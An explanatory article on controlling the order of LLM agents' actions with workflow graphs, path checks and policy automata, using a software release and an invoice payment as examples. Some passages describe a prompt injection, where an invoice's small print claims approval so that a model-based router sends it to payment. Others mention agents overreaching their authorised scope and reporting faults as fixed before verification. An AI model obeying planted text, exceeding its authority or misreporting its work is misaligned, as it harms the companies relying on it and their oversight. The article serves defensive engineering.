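# Workflow graphs that control the order of LLM agents' actions: testing before deployment, approval before payment

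## Agents, workflow graphs and rules about order

A workflow graph is a set of steps and the permitted transitions between them, which ordinary program code stores and executes. Developers use these graphs to control software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. If the only path to the step that releases a new version of a program leads through the step that tests it, a run cannot reach the release step without first going through the testing step, whatever text the model produces. Companies want this control because they now let LLMs do work with consequences outside a conversation, and much of that work has rules about order, such as testing software before deploying it or approving a payment before making it.

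### Agents and tool calls

An LLM on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are descriptions of functions it can request, such as searching a folder of files or sending a bank transfer. A tool call is a structured request to run one of these functions, containing the function's name and input values. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, the model requests an operation, and code on the developer's side or on Anthropic's servers runs it and returns the result. The model never runs anything itself, so developers can control its actions with code that refuses certain requests, such as a request to deploy.

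An agent is an LLM that acts by making tool calls in a loop. Software around the model executes each call and adds the result to the model's input. The loop ends when the model stops making calls or the software reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three components: the model, its tools, and the instructions that define how the agent should behave. Unless a developer does extra work, any rule about the order of actions is part of the instructions.

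Many tool calls only read information. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the program that persist after the run ends, such as an altered file, a sent email or a bank withdrawal. Order matters most when a side effect is hard to undo. A gate is a step that must succeed before the program can reach a particular action. A serious or irreversible action behind a gate is called a protected action.

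### Steps chosen by the model and steps fixed in code

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a developer wrote in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework frames the same choice as whether the model or the developer should decide what happens next. It describes a spectrum from a single agent with tools to a conventional pipeline with no LLM. Most real applications fall in between, where the graph controls the process and agents do the reasoning-heavy work inside some of its steps. An agent can therefore run its whole loop inside one step of a workflow.

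Anthropic considers agents a better choice than workflows for open-ended problems, where no one can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. Microsoft advises developers to try simpler patterns first and to use workflows when they need a guaranteed order that a single agent cannot reliably provide. One of its examples is a customer-onboarding process that includes a compliance check, account creation and, at some points, human approval.

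The parts of a graph have fairly settled names, which LangChain's *Graph API*, the documentation for the graph library LangGraph, sets out. A node is a step, in practice a function that reads data, does some work and returns a result. The work may be one model call, an entire agent, or code with no model in it. An edge is a permitted transition from one node to the next, and a fixed edge always leads to the same node. A router is a node that chooses which of several outgoing edges the run takes. In LangGraph, the developer writes it as a function attached to a "conditional edge". That function may apply a coded rule, such as sending the run to review only if the test program finished without an error. It may also ask a model a question and branch on the answer, which looks the same in a diagram as a coded rule.

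Nodes pass information through shared state, a record that every node can read and update. In a software release, the state might hold the changed files, the test results and whether a reviewer approved. In LangGraph, a new value overwrites the old one by default, and a node can write to any field in the graph's state, including fields outside its declared input. A "tests passed" field is therefore reliable only if every node that can write to it is reliable.

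A human checkpoint is a point where the run stops until a person responds. In LangGraph, the program saves its state and waits, indefinitely if necessary, and the code can then branch on the person's answer. Microsoft distinguishes checkpoints from tool approval, in which a person must confirm a particular tool call whenever the model makes it. A checkpoint occurs when the run reaches a defined place in the process, regardless of which tool the model requested.

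### A release and an invoice

The rest of the discussion uses two examples. In the first, a company uses an agent to fix a bug in its software and deploy the new version. In the second, the company uses an agent to process a supplier's bill.

| Example | Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Edit | The source code changes to remove the fault | A model, with tools that read and write files |
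| Release | Test | The test suite runs on the changed code | Ordinary code |
| Release | Review | A second reader examines the change | A person or another model |
| Release | Deploy | The new version goes into service | Ordinary code |
| Invoice | Read | Supplier, amount and bank account go from the document into the shared state | A model |
| Invoice | Match | The program compares them with the purchase order and the delivery record | Ordinary code |
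| Invoice | Approve | Someone with the authority to spend the money accepts or refuses | A person, at a human checkpoint |
| Invoice | Pay | The bank transfer goes out | Ordinary code |

The release graph has edges from edit to test, from test to review and from review to deploy. A failed test or a rejected review leads back to edit. There is no edge from edit to deploy. In the invoice graph, a mismatch or a refusal sends the invoice to a clerk and ends the run, and the only edge into pay comes from approve. Deploy and pay are the protected actions. Each is subject to a precedence rule, which allows an action only if another has happened before it. A response rule instead requires that one action be followed by another.

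The model still does the work that requires judgement about code or language. While it edits, it has tools to read and write files but not to deploy. The program deploys when it reaches the deploy node, not in response to a request from the model.

### Why a rule in a prompt is only probable

A developer could instead give one agent all the tools and write the rule in the prompt in plain English: "Run the test suite before you deploy." With a capable model, this makes the right order very likely. But the deploy tool is still available, and the model still samples each tool call from a probability distribution over possible outputs, so there is some chance that it deploys before testing.

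*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a workflow into two kinds. Looping, branching and sequencing must be executed exactly as specified, which programming languages already do. Summarising a text or writing code has no single correct output and requires reasoning under uncertainty, which is where LLMs are useful. Most agent frameworks give both kinds of work to the model, and Qi and colleagues consider this a category error that no better prompt or stronger model will fix. For example, suppose a task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A three-line loop in code visits all eight pages, while a model controlling the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

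The risk grows with the length of the task. If a model chooses the right next step with probability *p* at each of *n* decisions, and its errors are independent, a run has probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup> of containing no wrong choice. For *n* = 50, this is about 0.61 when *p* = 0.99 and about 0.95 when *p* = 0.999. These values are illustrative, because Qi and colleagues do not estimate *p*. Independence is also a simplification, since agents often notice a slip and repair it. But running a skipped test after deployment cannot undo a fault that customers have already met. The risk of skipping a gate also depends on the number of runs rather than the number of steps. A model that skips the test once in a thousand releases, on average, has about a 63 per cent chance of skipping it at least once in the next thousand.

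Real instructions contain many rules. Qi and colleagues print a list from one of their own production agents, in which "run the test suite locally before pushing" appears among rules about file names, type hints and commit messages. They say that compliance falls as the list grows, and that models tend to break the procedural rules first, because following them requires keeping track of the current step in the process. They cite two benchmark papers from 2023 and 2024 for this and report no figures of their own. The discussion of run-time blocking covers measured rates for newer models.

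The usual fixes still let the model choose the order of its actions. A retry is sampled from the model, and so is a plan that the model writes before it starts. If the plan omits a step, software that follows it exactly will skip that step. Some developers force the model's output into a valid format, which guarantees that a call to deploy is well formed, but the model can still make that call too early.

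Qi and colleagues therefore have the program control the workflow and call the model only where it is needed. Developers declare the nodes and edges of a LangGraph workflow before the run, whereas in this design functions call further functions as the work requires, so the graph takes shape while the program runs. In both designs, the rule about order is written in code.

In the reported evaluation, an agent built this way completed 86.8 per cent of tasks in three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, with at most 15 steps per task. On the public leaderboard, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 72.1 per cent with up to 100 steps, and the best other entry scored 80.4 per cent. This is a good result for a practical system, but it measures finished tasks rather than broken rules, and it does not separate the effect of coded control flow from the rest of the engineering.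 The argument about sampling rests on how the two kinds of system work, not on this result.

A model that skips a test once in a million runs would surely be good enough for some tasks, since engineers accept small failure probabilities everywhere. But the rate can change, because it depends on the text the model receives, and other people write some of that text. Qi and colleagues limit their claim in two ways. They accept that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with the model in control, and they leave some decisions inside the workflow to the model, including whether a check passed. A gate that depends on such a judgement holds only with some probability, even though its edges are in code.

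Long before LLMs, organizations used systems and rules to fix the order of work rather than leaving it to the people doing the work. Business workflow engines run steps in a predefined order; Qi and colleagues mention Airflow and Temporal as engines that fix a workflow's composition before execution. Under change control, software teams require a passing test run and a second person's review before a change goes into service. Accounting departments separate duties so that the clerk who enters a supplier's bill cannot also release the payment.

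### Three sources of a wrong order

A workflow graph runs as the developer wrote it, which may not be what the developer intended. LangChain warns against giving one node both a fixed edge and a router, because both paths can then run. Suppose a developer connects the test node directly to review for a demonstration, later adds a router that sends failed versions back to edit, and forgets to delete the old edge. A failed version then goes to both edit and review. Pauses can also cause errors. LangChain explains that when a person answers at a LangGraph checkpoint, the node restarts from its first line, so a node that enters an invoice in the ledger and then waits for approval will enter it twice. Both errors come from the developer's code, so a better model would not prevent them.

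**A model's error or overreach** is the kind of problem a graph helps with most, provided that the model has no other route to the protected action. An agent in the edit node has another route if it has an unrestricted command line and the production password. Error covers the skipped steps and premature stops that Qi and colleagues describe, including an agent reporting a fault as resolved before the verifying step has run. Overreach means going beyond what the user authorised, often while trying to finish the task. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

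Agents read material written by strangers, which can contain instructions or false statements. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text planted to redirect a model. For example, a supplier's invoice might say in small print that the finance director has already approved it for immediate payment. OpenAI tests for prompt injection separately from overreach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts prompt injection under robustness and obeying restrictions under alignment. The effect of the line on the invoice depends on the graph. If the approve step is a human checkpoint, the line may corrupt the data that the read step extracts, but the run still stops and waits for a person. If a developer has replaced the checkpoint with a router that uses a model to check whether the invoice has been approved, the line can send the run to the pay step along an edge that the developer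 drew.

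## How a missing edge rules out a sequence of actions

The release graph has no edge from edit to deploy. Every run must follow the graph's edges, so no run can go directly from edit to deploy, even if a model makes a mistake or follows an instruction that a stranger planted.

### Paths, traces and reachability

A path is a sequence of nodes in which each node has an edge to the next. Deploy is reachable from Start if a path leads from Start to Deploy. A trace is the sequence of steps and tool calls that one run performs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a narrower definition that includes only tool calls, because a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it makes.

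When a program follows a graph one step at a time, every trace is a path. Ramadge and Wonham start from the same idea in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey of control theory for systems such as factories and communication networks. In their model, a system begins in an initial state and produces events by following the edges of a graph, so the possible sequences of events are exactly those along paths from the initial state.

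Every path from Start to Deploy passes through Test if and only if deleting Test, together with every edge into or out of it, makes Deploy unreachable from Start. The deletion removes every path through Test and leaves all other paths intact, so Deploy stays reachable exactly when some path in the original graph avoids Test.

Developers can therefore write a simple automated check that deletes one node and searches from Start. If the test node is deleted from the release graph, the search reaches edit and stops, because the only way forward from edit was through test. The search visits each node and follows each edge at most once, so it is fast even for a large graph.

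The argument does not depend on what the model writes. A model may write the code in the edit step and even choose an edge at a router, but it can only choose among edges that the developer drew. Since the condition covers all paths, it covers all of the model's choices. Van der Aalst, in *Workflow Verification*, handles human decisions in business processes the same way. Because no one can fully model how a manager or a complex application decides, he treats every choice as non-deterministic, which means that the analysis allows for each outgoing edge. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, draw the same conclusion about planted instructions. If an instruction leads a model to request a deployment before the required steps have happened, the software refuses the request "regardless of its wording".

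### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the program executes the graph that the developer checked and moves only along its edges, and the model cannot alter the graph or the record of the run's current position. The deploy node must also be the only way to deploy. If an agent deploys another way, such as with the command line and production password mentioned earlier, the trace contains a deployment that does not correspond to the deploy node, and the argument about paths no longer applies.

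Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), makes similar assumptions about monitors, which are mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. A monitor must be able to stop the program and must receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. Schneider adds that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, and some ways may be obscure. Similarly, a new version of a program might go into service through the deploy tool, a direct upload to the server, or a merge that triggers an automatic release. Security engineers call it "complete mediation" when every route passes through the check, and the discussion of run-time blocking covers how to achieve it.

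Gu and Zhu also separate the two parts of the guarantee. They prove safety for their mathematical model, and the result applies to a running system only if the model tracks that system accurately and every action goes through the checking software. The usefulness of a proof about a graph therefore depends on how well engineers connect the graph to the real deploy command.

### Precedence rules and response rules

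In everyday language, "approval, then payment" could mean a precedence rule or a response rule, but a single trace can satisfy one and break the other.

| Trace | Precedence: pay only after an approval | Response: a payment follows every approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read, Match, Approve, End | Satisfied | Broken |
| Read, Pay, Approve, Pay, End | Broken | Satisfied |

In the top trace, someone approves the invoice but the supplier never gets the money. In the bottom trace, the first payment goes out before anyone has approved it, and nothing later can change that.

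A missing edge can enforce a precedence rule because breaking the rule takes a particular step, which the program can block. A run can break a response rule by stopping, and blocking steps does not prevent that. Schneider proved more generally that a monitor that works by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation reaches a point after which no continuation can repair it. This is because the monitor has access only to the steps so far, so it must accept or reject each run without comparing it with other possible runs. If it rejects a partial run, it must also reject every continuation, because the program might stop at that point. It must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps.

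In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the result to software that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls, using the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". When the agent requests the payment, the software cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the software cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the agent sent the confirmation, and then release both, could enforce the rule.

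Adding a deadline turns a response rule into a safety property, because a violation then happens at a definite moment. Schneider points out that this does not always make the rule enforceable. A monitor that works by stopping the program cannot guarantee a ledger entry within an hour of a payment, because time keeps passing after the program stops. It can enforce a limit counted in the program's steps by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

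A workflow graph can still partly enforce response rules. Suppose every path from Pay to End passes through Record, a step that enters the payment in the ledger. Then every run that pays and reaches End has recorded the payment. The developer can verify this with the same deletion check, by deleting Record and confirming that no path leads from Pay to End. A crash between Pay and Record leaves a payment with no ledger entry, so the developer also needs software that resumes interrupted runs.

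### Code that changes after the test

Requiring every path from Start to pass through Test is too weak for many workflows. For example, a release graph might have seven nodes: Start, Edit, Test, Review, Fix, Deploy and End. A run goes from Start through Edit and Test to Review. If the reviewer accepts the change, the run continues to Deploy and End. If the reviewer wants a small correction, the run goes to Fix, where a model changes the code, and then directly to Deploy without returning to Test.

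The graph satisfies the condition that every path from Start to Deploy passes through Test. But it also allows the path Start, Edit, Test, Review, Fix, Deploy. On this path, Fix changes the code after Test, so the final version is deployed untested.

The company wants a test to have run since the last code change whenever a run reaches Deploy. In any trace that breaks this rule, the path from the last code change to Deploy avoids Test. Conversely, if such a path exists and a run can reach its first step, a run can follow the path and deploy untested code. Every path to Deploy from a step that changes the code must therefore pass through Test. Start counts as one of these steps because a run begins with untested code, so this condition includes the simpler one.

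To check the rule about testing, a developer deletes Test and searches from Start, Edit and Fix. The search from Fix reaches Deploy immediately. Replacing the edge from Fix to Deploy with one from Fix to Test removes the problem, and the corrected code also goes through Review again. If the developer later adds an edge from Test to Deploy to avoid a second review, that rule still holds, but a run can now deploy code without a review. The developer therefore has to check each gate separately, with that gate deleted.

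The check also depends on a complete list of the steps that change the code. If the reviewing model has a tool that writes files, Review belongs on that list, and its edge to Deploy breaks the rule.

### One approval and two payments

Suppose the company pays an invoice in two instalments and requires a separate approval for each. The steps run in this order: Read, Match, Approve, Pay 1, Pay 2. Every path to either payment passes through Approve, but both payments use the same approval, which breaks the rule.

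A payment uses up an approval, just as a code change invalidates a test result, so the condition has the same form. Every path from Start to a payment, or from one payment to the next, must pass through Approve. The edge from Pay 1 to Pay 2 violates this condition. So does an edge from a payment node back to itself, which a developer might add to retry the payment when the connection to the bank fails. If the bank had already made the transfer when the connection failed, the retry pays the supplier twice.

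A company might instead require only that the number of payments never exceed the number of approvals. This looser rule allows the trace Approve, Approve, Pay, Pay, which breaks the path condition because the second payment follows the first with no approval in between. Gu and Zhu enforce this kind of rule with a Petri net, a graph in which "places" hold marks and each action removes marks from some places and adds them to others. In the invoice example, Approve would add a mark to a place for unused approvals and Pay would remove one, so no payment could happen while the place was empty. In their release example, one extra place of this kind keeps deployments from exceeding approvals, however many approvals there are. An automaton with a finite number of states would need a fixed limit on unused approvals, because it uses a separate state for each count.

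Counting approvals does not establish that an approval was for the supplier and amount being paid. That requires a link between the approval and the payment, which a later section covers.

### The policy automaton

Path conditions become awkward as rules get more complicated. A more general method is to write the rule as a policy automaton, a small state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and enters a violation state when a step breaks the rule. Schneider calls his version a security automaton. His first example has two states and forbids sending messages after reading a file.

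The release rule needs three states: untested, tested and violation. The automaton starts in untested and changes state as follows.

| Current state | After Edit or Fix | After Test | After Deploy | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Untested | Tested | Violation | Untested |
| Tested | Untested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

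To check whether any run can break the rule, a developer combines the automaton and the graph into a new graph called the product. Each state of the product pairs the node that the run has just completed with the automaton's state after that node. With seven nodes and three automaton states, there are at most 21 pairs. The rule holds for every run if no pair containing "violation" is reachable.

For the graph with the edge from Fix to Deploy, the search starts at (Start, untested) and continues to (Edit, untested), (Test, tested) and (Review, tested). If the reviewer accepts, the run moves to (Deploy, tested) and then (End, tested). If the reviewer asks for a correction, the run moves to (Fix, untested) and then (Deploy, violation). The search finds nine reachable pairs, including (Deploy, violation) and (End, violation). It also returns the exact path to the violation, so the developer can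 see what to repair. If the edge from Fix goes to Test instead, seven pairs are reachable and none contains a violation.

The same automaton can check tool calls while an agent runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the result still complies with its rules, such as requiring a login before a particular call. *VIGIL* (2026) likewise treats "permitted only if preceded by a specific guard" as a safety property of a finite trace.

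Adding a second three-state automaton for reviews to the product gives up to 63 pairs, and Ramadge and Wonham note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. For precedence rules, developers can often avoid the large product by checking each rule separately. Schneider shows that a combination of safety rules rejects a run exactly when at least one of the rules does, so two searches of at most 21 pairs each give the same answer.

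The logic that enforces a rule may also be much smaller than the product. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms. A controller that can shut every door but one must keep the animals apart while letting both return to their starting rooms. The product has 25 states, one for each combination of positions, but the least restrictive controller has only two.

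Rules that work separately can still conflict. Suppose one team requires a test as the last step before deployment, and another requires a review as the last step. A graph can enforce either rule and still allow deployment, but a graph that enforces both prevents all deployment, even though no run breaks a rule. Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if every partial run can be completed, and they show that two nonblocking controllers can block when they operate together.

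### Test results and other uncontrollable events

"Test ran" is a weaker condition than "Test passed". In the seven-node graph, the edge from Test to Review has no condition, so a version that fails every test still goes to Review and may reach Deploy. This graph passes the path check because the test step ran.

The solution is to give each test outcome its own node. Test leads to either Passed or Failed, Passed leads to Review, and Failed leads back to Edit. Every path from a step that changes the code to Deploy must now go through Passed. This stricter condition detects the mistake described earlier, in which a developer adds a router after Test but forgets to delete the old fixed edge to Review, because that edge bypasses Passed. In the policy automaton, only a pass leads to the tested state, and a failure leads to untested. An approval step also needs separate outcomes, because a manager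 can refuse.

Path analysis cannot show whether the router chose the correct outcome. Van der Aalst's analysis includes routing decisions but not the data that people or programs base them on. If the router reads the test program's exit code, Passed means that the program reported success, but if a model judges the result from the log, Passed means only that the model thought the tests had succeeded. A later section covers branches that depend on a model's judgment.

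A test result is also what Ramadge and Wonham call an uncontrollable event. In their theory, a supervisor is a controller that tracks the events so far and determines which controllable events may happen next. It cannot prevent uncontrollable events, such as a machine breaking down. Similarly, the program can block a deployment, but it cannot make a test pass or prevent an outage. A supervisor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if no uncontrollable event can take a run from permitted to forbidden behaviour. If one can, the supervisor must intervene earlier, at the last controllable step before that event.

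Gu and Zhu found a practical case of this in their release agent. An incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has started. If the rollout has no further step that the supervisor can refuse, the new version may go live during the freeze. They therefore divide the rollout into two phases, so that the supervisor can still refuse the second. In a workflow graph, this means placing one gate before the rollout starts and another after.

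### Parallel branches and joins

So far, each run has been at one node at a time. Many workflows run steps in parallel to save time. A trace is then an interleaving, which mixes the steps of several paths in the order they finish.

Parallel branches can hide a violation from the path check. Suppose Edit starts two branches at once. One runs Test and then Deploy. The other runs Format, which rewrites the source files in the company's style, and then goes to End. No path leads from Format to Deploy, and every path from Edit to Deploy goes through Test, so the graph passes the check. But the trace Edit, Test, Format, Deploy is possible, and in that trace the deployed files changed after the test.

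The developer needs a join, a point where the run waits for several branches to finish. If Test starts only after all branches that change the code have finished, and no new change can begin before Deploy, the test covers the final version.

A missing join causes a different problem if Test and Review run in parallel and both lead to Deploy. If Deploy starts as soon as either branch arrives, it can run before the tests finish, and it may run again when the other branch arrives. A join before Deploy makes it wait for both steps. With the join in place, the simple path check wrongly reports an error because the path through Review avoids Test. A correct analysis must treat the join as reachable only when all the branches it waits for can arrive.

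Petri nets represent this directly, since an action can occur only when all of its input places hold marks. Van der Aalst uses them to analyse a process for handling complaints, in which two parallel branches meet at a point that does not wait for both. Some combinations of events leave one branch stuck, and if both branches time out, the process performs one of its later steps twice. In an invoice workflow, the same mistake could lead to paying a supplier twice. The opposite mistake is to require both branches to finish after a choice that starts only one of them, which leaves the run waiting forever for the other.

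Van der Aalst's test for such errors, called soundness, requires that a run can finish from every state it can reach, that no work remains in progress when it finishes, and that every step is possible in at least one run. The check is practical for most business processes, which he says usually have fewer than 100 tasks and fewer than 200,000 states. *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, cites earlier studies that found such errors in more than 10 per cent of over 2,000 process models, and in 20.9 per cent of the 604 models in a reference collection from the software company SAP. Many of the errors in the SAP collection came from a split of one type meeting a join of another. These models describe business processes, so the error rates may not apply to agents' workflows, but the same combinations of splits and joins can cause errors there too.

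Soundness guarantees that a run can finish. Van der Aalst can conclude that it will finish only by assuming that the people and programs making the choices won't send it around a loop forever, which he considers reasonable for business processes. The assumption is less safe with an LLM, which may fail to fix a bug and cycle between Edit and Test indefinitely, so the graph needs a limit on the number of attempts and an edge that sends the run to a person when it reaches that limit.

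Soundness and precedence rules cover different errors. A graph that goes from Edit to Deploy to End is sound, but it deploys untested code on every run. Schneider's analysis shows that removing possible runs never breaks a safety property. A graph with no edge into Deploy therefore satisfies every precedence rule about deployment, but it is unsound because Deploy can never run.

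## Building the graph and checking it before it runs

Checking that every path to Deploy passes through Test is easy once the graph is available. But developers define the graph in code by calling a framework's functions, and some of those calls determine the next step only during the run. A checking tool must first recover the nodes and edges from the code, and its result applies only to the ones it recovers.

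### Branches and jumps in current frameworks

In LangGraph, a developer can give a conditional edge a path map, a table that assigns a node to each value the router may return. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in LangChain's `create_agent` function, where the router could return the name of a node that was missing from the map. The run then crashed instead of following an undefined edge, which is the safer way for a gate to fail.

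LangGraph also lets a node return a Command, an object that updates the state and names the next node. The route is then written inside the node's function instead of in the graph's edges. In LangChain's JavaScript examples, the developer lists the possible destinations in an option called `ends`. If the list omits a destination that the function can return, a diagram drawn from the list lacks that edge. A Command also leaves the node's fixed edges active. If a review node has a fixed edge to deploy and returns a Command that sends a rejected version back to edit, deploy still runs. LangChain advises developers to keep routing in edges unless they need Command or a construct called Send, which starts parallel copies of a node during the run.

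In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer builds the graph by chaining calls that add edges, and the steps send typed messages along those edges. A step can accept a message only if it has a handler for that type. In one bug report that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a step sent a "JailbreakDecision" message that no later step could accept, so the message was not delivered even though the edge existed.

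In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), developers set the order of actions by nesting agents inside a SequentialAgent, a ParallelAgent or a LoopAgent (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, *Agentproof*, 2026). The release example could be a sequence of three parts: a loop over edit and test, then review, then deploy. If the loop stops after a fixed number of rounds while the tests still fail, the sequence continues to review unless the developer adds a check after the loop.

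Some graphs don't specify the order of tool calls. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *Best Practices for Enforcing Tool Call Order in LangGraph?*, Eniola asks how to guarantee that customers see the available insurance plans and the details of one plan before an agent enrols them. The graph in the reply has one node for the model and one for all three tools, with edges in both directions. Edges can't set the order of tools that share a node, so the reply puts the condition inside the enrolment tool, a method covered in the discussion of run-time blocking.

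The reply also recommends turning off parallel tool calls, because tools that run in the same step all read the state as it was before that step. Parallel calls are only an inconvenience for enrolment, since the tool won't proceed until an earlier step has recorded the review. They could be dangerous in a release, because a deploy call running alongside an edit call would still read "tests passed" from before the edit.

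### What runs again after a pause

A LangGraph node pauses for a person by calling `interrupt`, which stops the run by raising an exception. After the person answers, the node restarts from its first line, and the call returns the answer. If the node called another graph as a function and the pause occurred inside that graph, the calling node also restarts from its first line. LangChain warns against wrapping `interrupt` in a general error handler, which would catch the exception and prevent the pause. The error handler would then determine what happens to the payment.

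Node code has no supported way to tell whether a person has just resumed the run. According to a reply in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, another thread on LangChain's forum, an internal flag exists, but LangGraph also sets it when retrying a failed node. LangChain therefore recommends placing side effects after the pause, preferably in their own node, and making them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further. Even if the bank transfer comes after the approval, a retry can pay the supplier twice unless the bank recognises and ignores the repeated request.

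A node that pauses more than once carries another risk, because LangGraph matches saved answers to pauses by position. Suppose a node goes through a list of unpaid invoices and asks a manager to approve each one. The manager approves the first, but by the time the node restarts, a more urgent invoice has moved to the top of the list. The saved approval now applies to an invoice the manager has never seen. LangChain tells developers to keep the pauses in the same order on every execution, and asking about only one invoice per node also avoids the problem.

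By default, LangGraph accepts any value as the manager's answer, and the developer must declare a type for the program to reject unsuitable ones. Without a declared type, a Python program that only checks `if answer` before paying will pay even when the manager types "no", because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

Some companies approve payments in a separate system. In that case, LangChain advises treating the answer to the pause only as a sign that the person has returned, and looking up the decision in the approval system. If the decision is still pending, the node pauses again instead of submitting a second request.

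*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes an alternative to restarting a node. Engines such as Temporal record the outcome of each step in a log that the program can only add to. After an interruption, the engine replays the workflow and reads the recorded outcomes from the log instead of repeating those steps. But if a crash occurs between the bank's transfer and the log entry, the engine still has no record of the payment.

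### How often public workflows include a human

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied n8n, an open-source platform where users build automations by connecting blocks, called nodes, in a visual editor. They collected public templates, kept those with at least one LLM component and two executable nodes, and removed duplicates, which left 6,003 workflows. From each LLM node, they searched up to six steps ahead for an external action, such as sending an email or writing to a database, and examined the steps in between.

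| Path from LLM to external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through coded logic, such as a condition or parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No detected logic or human control in between | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Passes through a human decision | 167 | 2.78% |
| No external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No LLM node that the search could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

The top two rows make up 68.32 per cent of the sample. Among the 4,268 workflows where an LLM's output could reach an external action, about 4 per cent had a human decision on the way. This overstates how many actions a human controls, because a workflow counted as human-controlled if just one of its paths went through a person. But the search required strong signs of human control, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and could have missed approval steps with vaguer names.

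A single path to a human reviewer is weak evidence that a workflow requires approval for every action. One template in the study extracts fields from supplier invoices, removes duplicates and compares the rest with a database. It sends ambiguous invoices to a reviewer on Slack and processes the others without review. That may be sensible for keeping records, but a payment workflow with the same structure would let most invoices through without approval. Another template has a more careful checkpoint. It sends out approved text, moves rejected text to a separate step, and refers a request to a manager if nobody answers in time.

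The figures show that the examples people copy rarely include a human approval step. They do not describe companies' private workflows, because the sample consists of public templates, many of which may be demonstrations. They also do not measure what share of designs are unsafe, since some actions, such as an automatic message to a colleague, may need no approval.

### Agentproof: from source code to a search

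Agentproof, built by Xavier and colleagues, checks a workflow graph without running the agent. It reads a workflow from LangGraph, Google ADK, CrewAI or AutoGen and converts it into a common format. It gives each node a type, such as LLM, tool, router or human, and lists the tools for each tool node. It also labels each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. Agentproof then runs six checks on the converted graph.

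| Check | What must hold | A fault it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable exits | A path leads from the entry to every exit | No edge leads to End |
| A way out | Every reachable node has a path to an exit | Edit and Test send the run back and forth forever |
| No dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | A mismatch leads to a clerk node that nobody connected |
| Router edges | Every edge out of a router is conditional | A leftover fixed edge from the router to Review |
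| Human present | The graph contains a human node | Match leads straight to Pay, and nobody approves |
| Declared tools | Every tool node lists its tools | A deploy node with an empty list, which a search for "deploy" would miss |

When a check fails, Agentproof usually prints a path to the fault. In one test workflow, a developer added a node that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgot to connect it to the send node. The tool prints the path from the start through the classifier and the router to the draft node, where the run would stop. Running the agent would reveal the fault only if someone sent it a normal-priority email.

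A graph can contain a human node and still have paths that bypass it. An invoice graph with a clerk on the mismatch branch passes the check even if every matching invoice goes straight to Pay. Agentproof therefore has an optional, stronger version of the check. The developer names the sensitive tools, and the program removes all human nodes and searches from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path leads to that tool without passing through a human node.

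This is the deletion check from the previous section, but it deletes all human nodes at once, so it is weaker than deleting Approve alone. Suppose a clerk confirms the supplier's address early in the workflow, and a developer removes the approval step. Deleting the clerk's node still leaves no path from the entry to Pay, so the check passes even though nobody approves the spending.

To check other rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with a policy automaton and searches the product, as the previous section described. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies, applied them to 18 workflows, and generated ten random runs of each workflow for comparison. In one workflow, the product search found a path without the required review, and none of the ten random runs had followed that path.

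Of the 18 workflows, 5 had structural defects and 10 had no human node. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and put defects in on purpose, so these counts don't show how common such defects are in practice. The result shows that the tool finds the faults it is meant to find, but the paper's conclusion goes further and refers to defects in "real-world agent workflow patterns". A workflow without a human node is also not necessarily faulty. The reported precision for that check is 0.75, with one false alarm, which implies that three of the 10 were clear problems and six were debatable.

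The structural checks are fast enough to be practical. They took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, while the graphs in the collection had between 5 and 12 nodes.

### A deployment policy that accepts unapproved deployments

One of the 15 policies is named `deploy_requires_approval`. Xavier and colleagues print it as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F means "eventually", so if the agent deploys, an approval must eventually follow. This is a response rule, but a company that requires approval before deployment wants a precedence rule.

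The printed definition is even weaker. The automaton starts in an idle state, moves to a waiting state after a deployment, and returns to idle after an approval. It enters the violation state only if a second deployment occurs while it is waiting.

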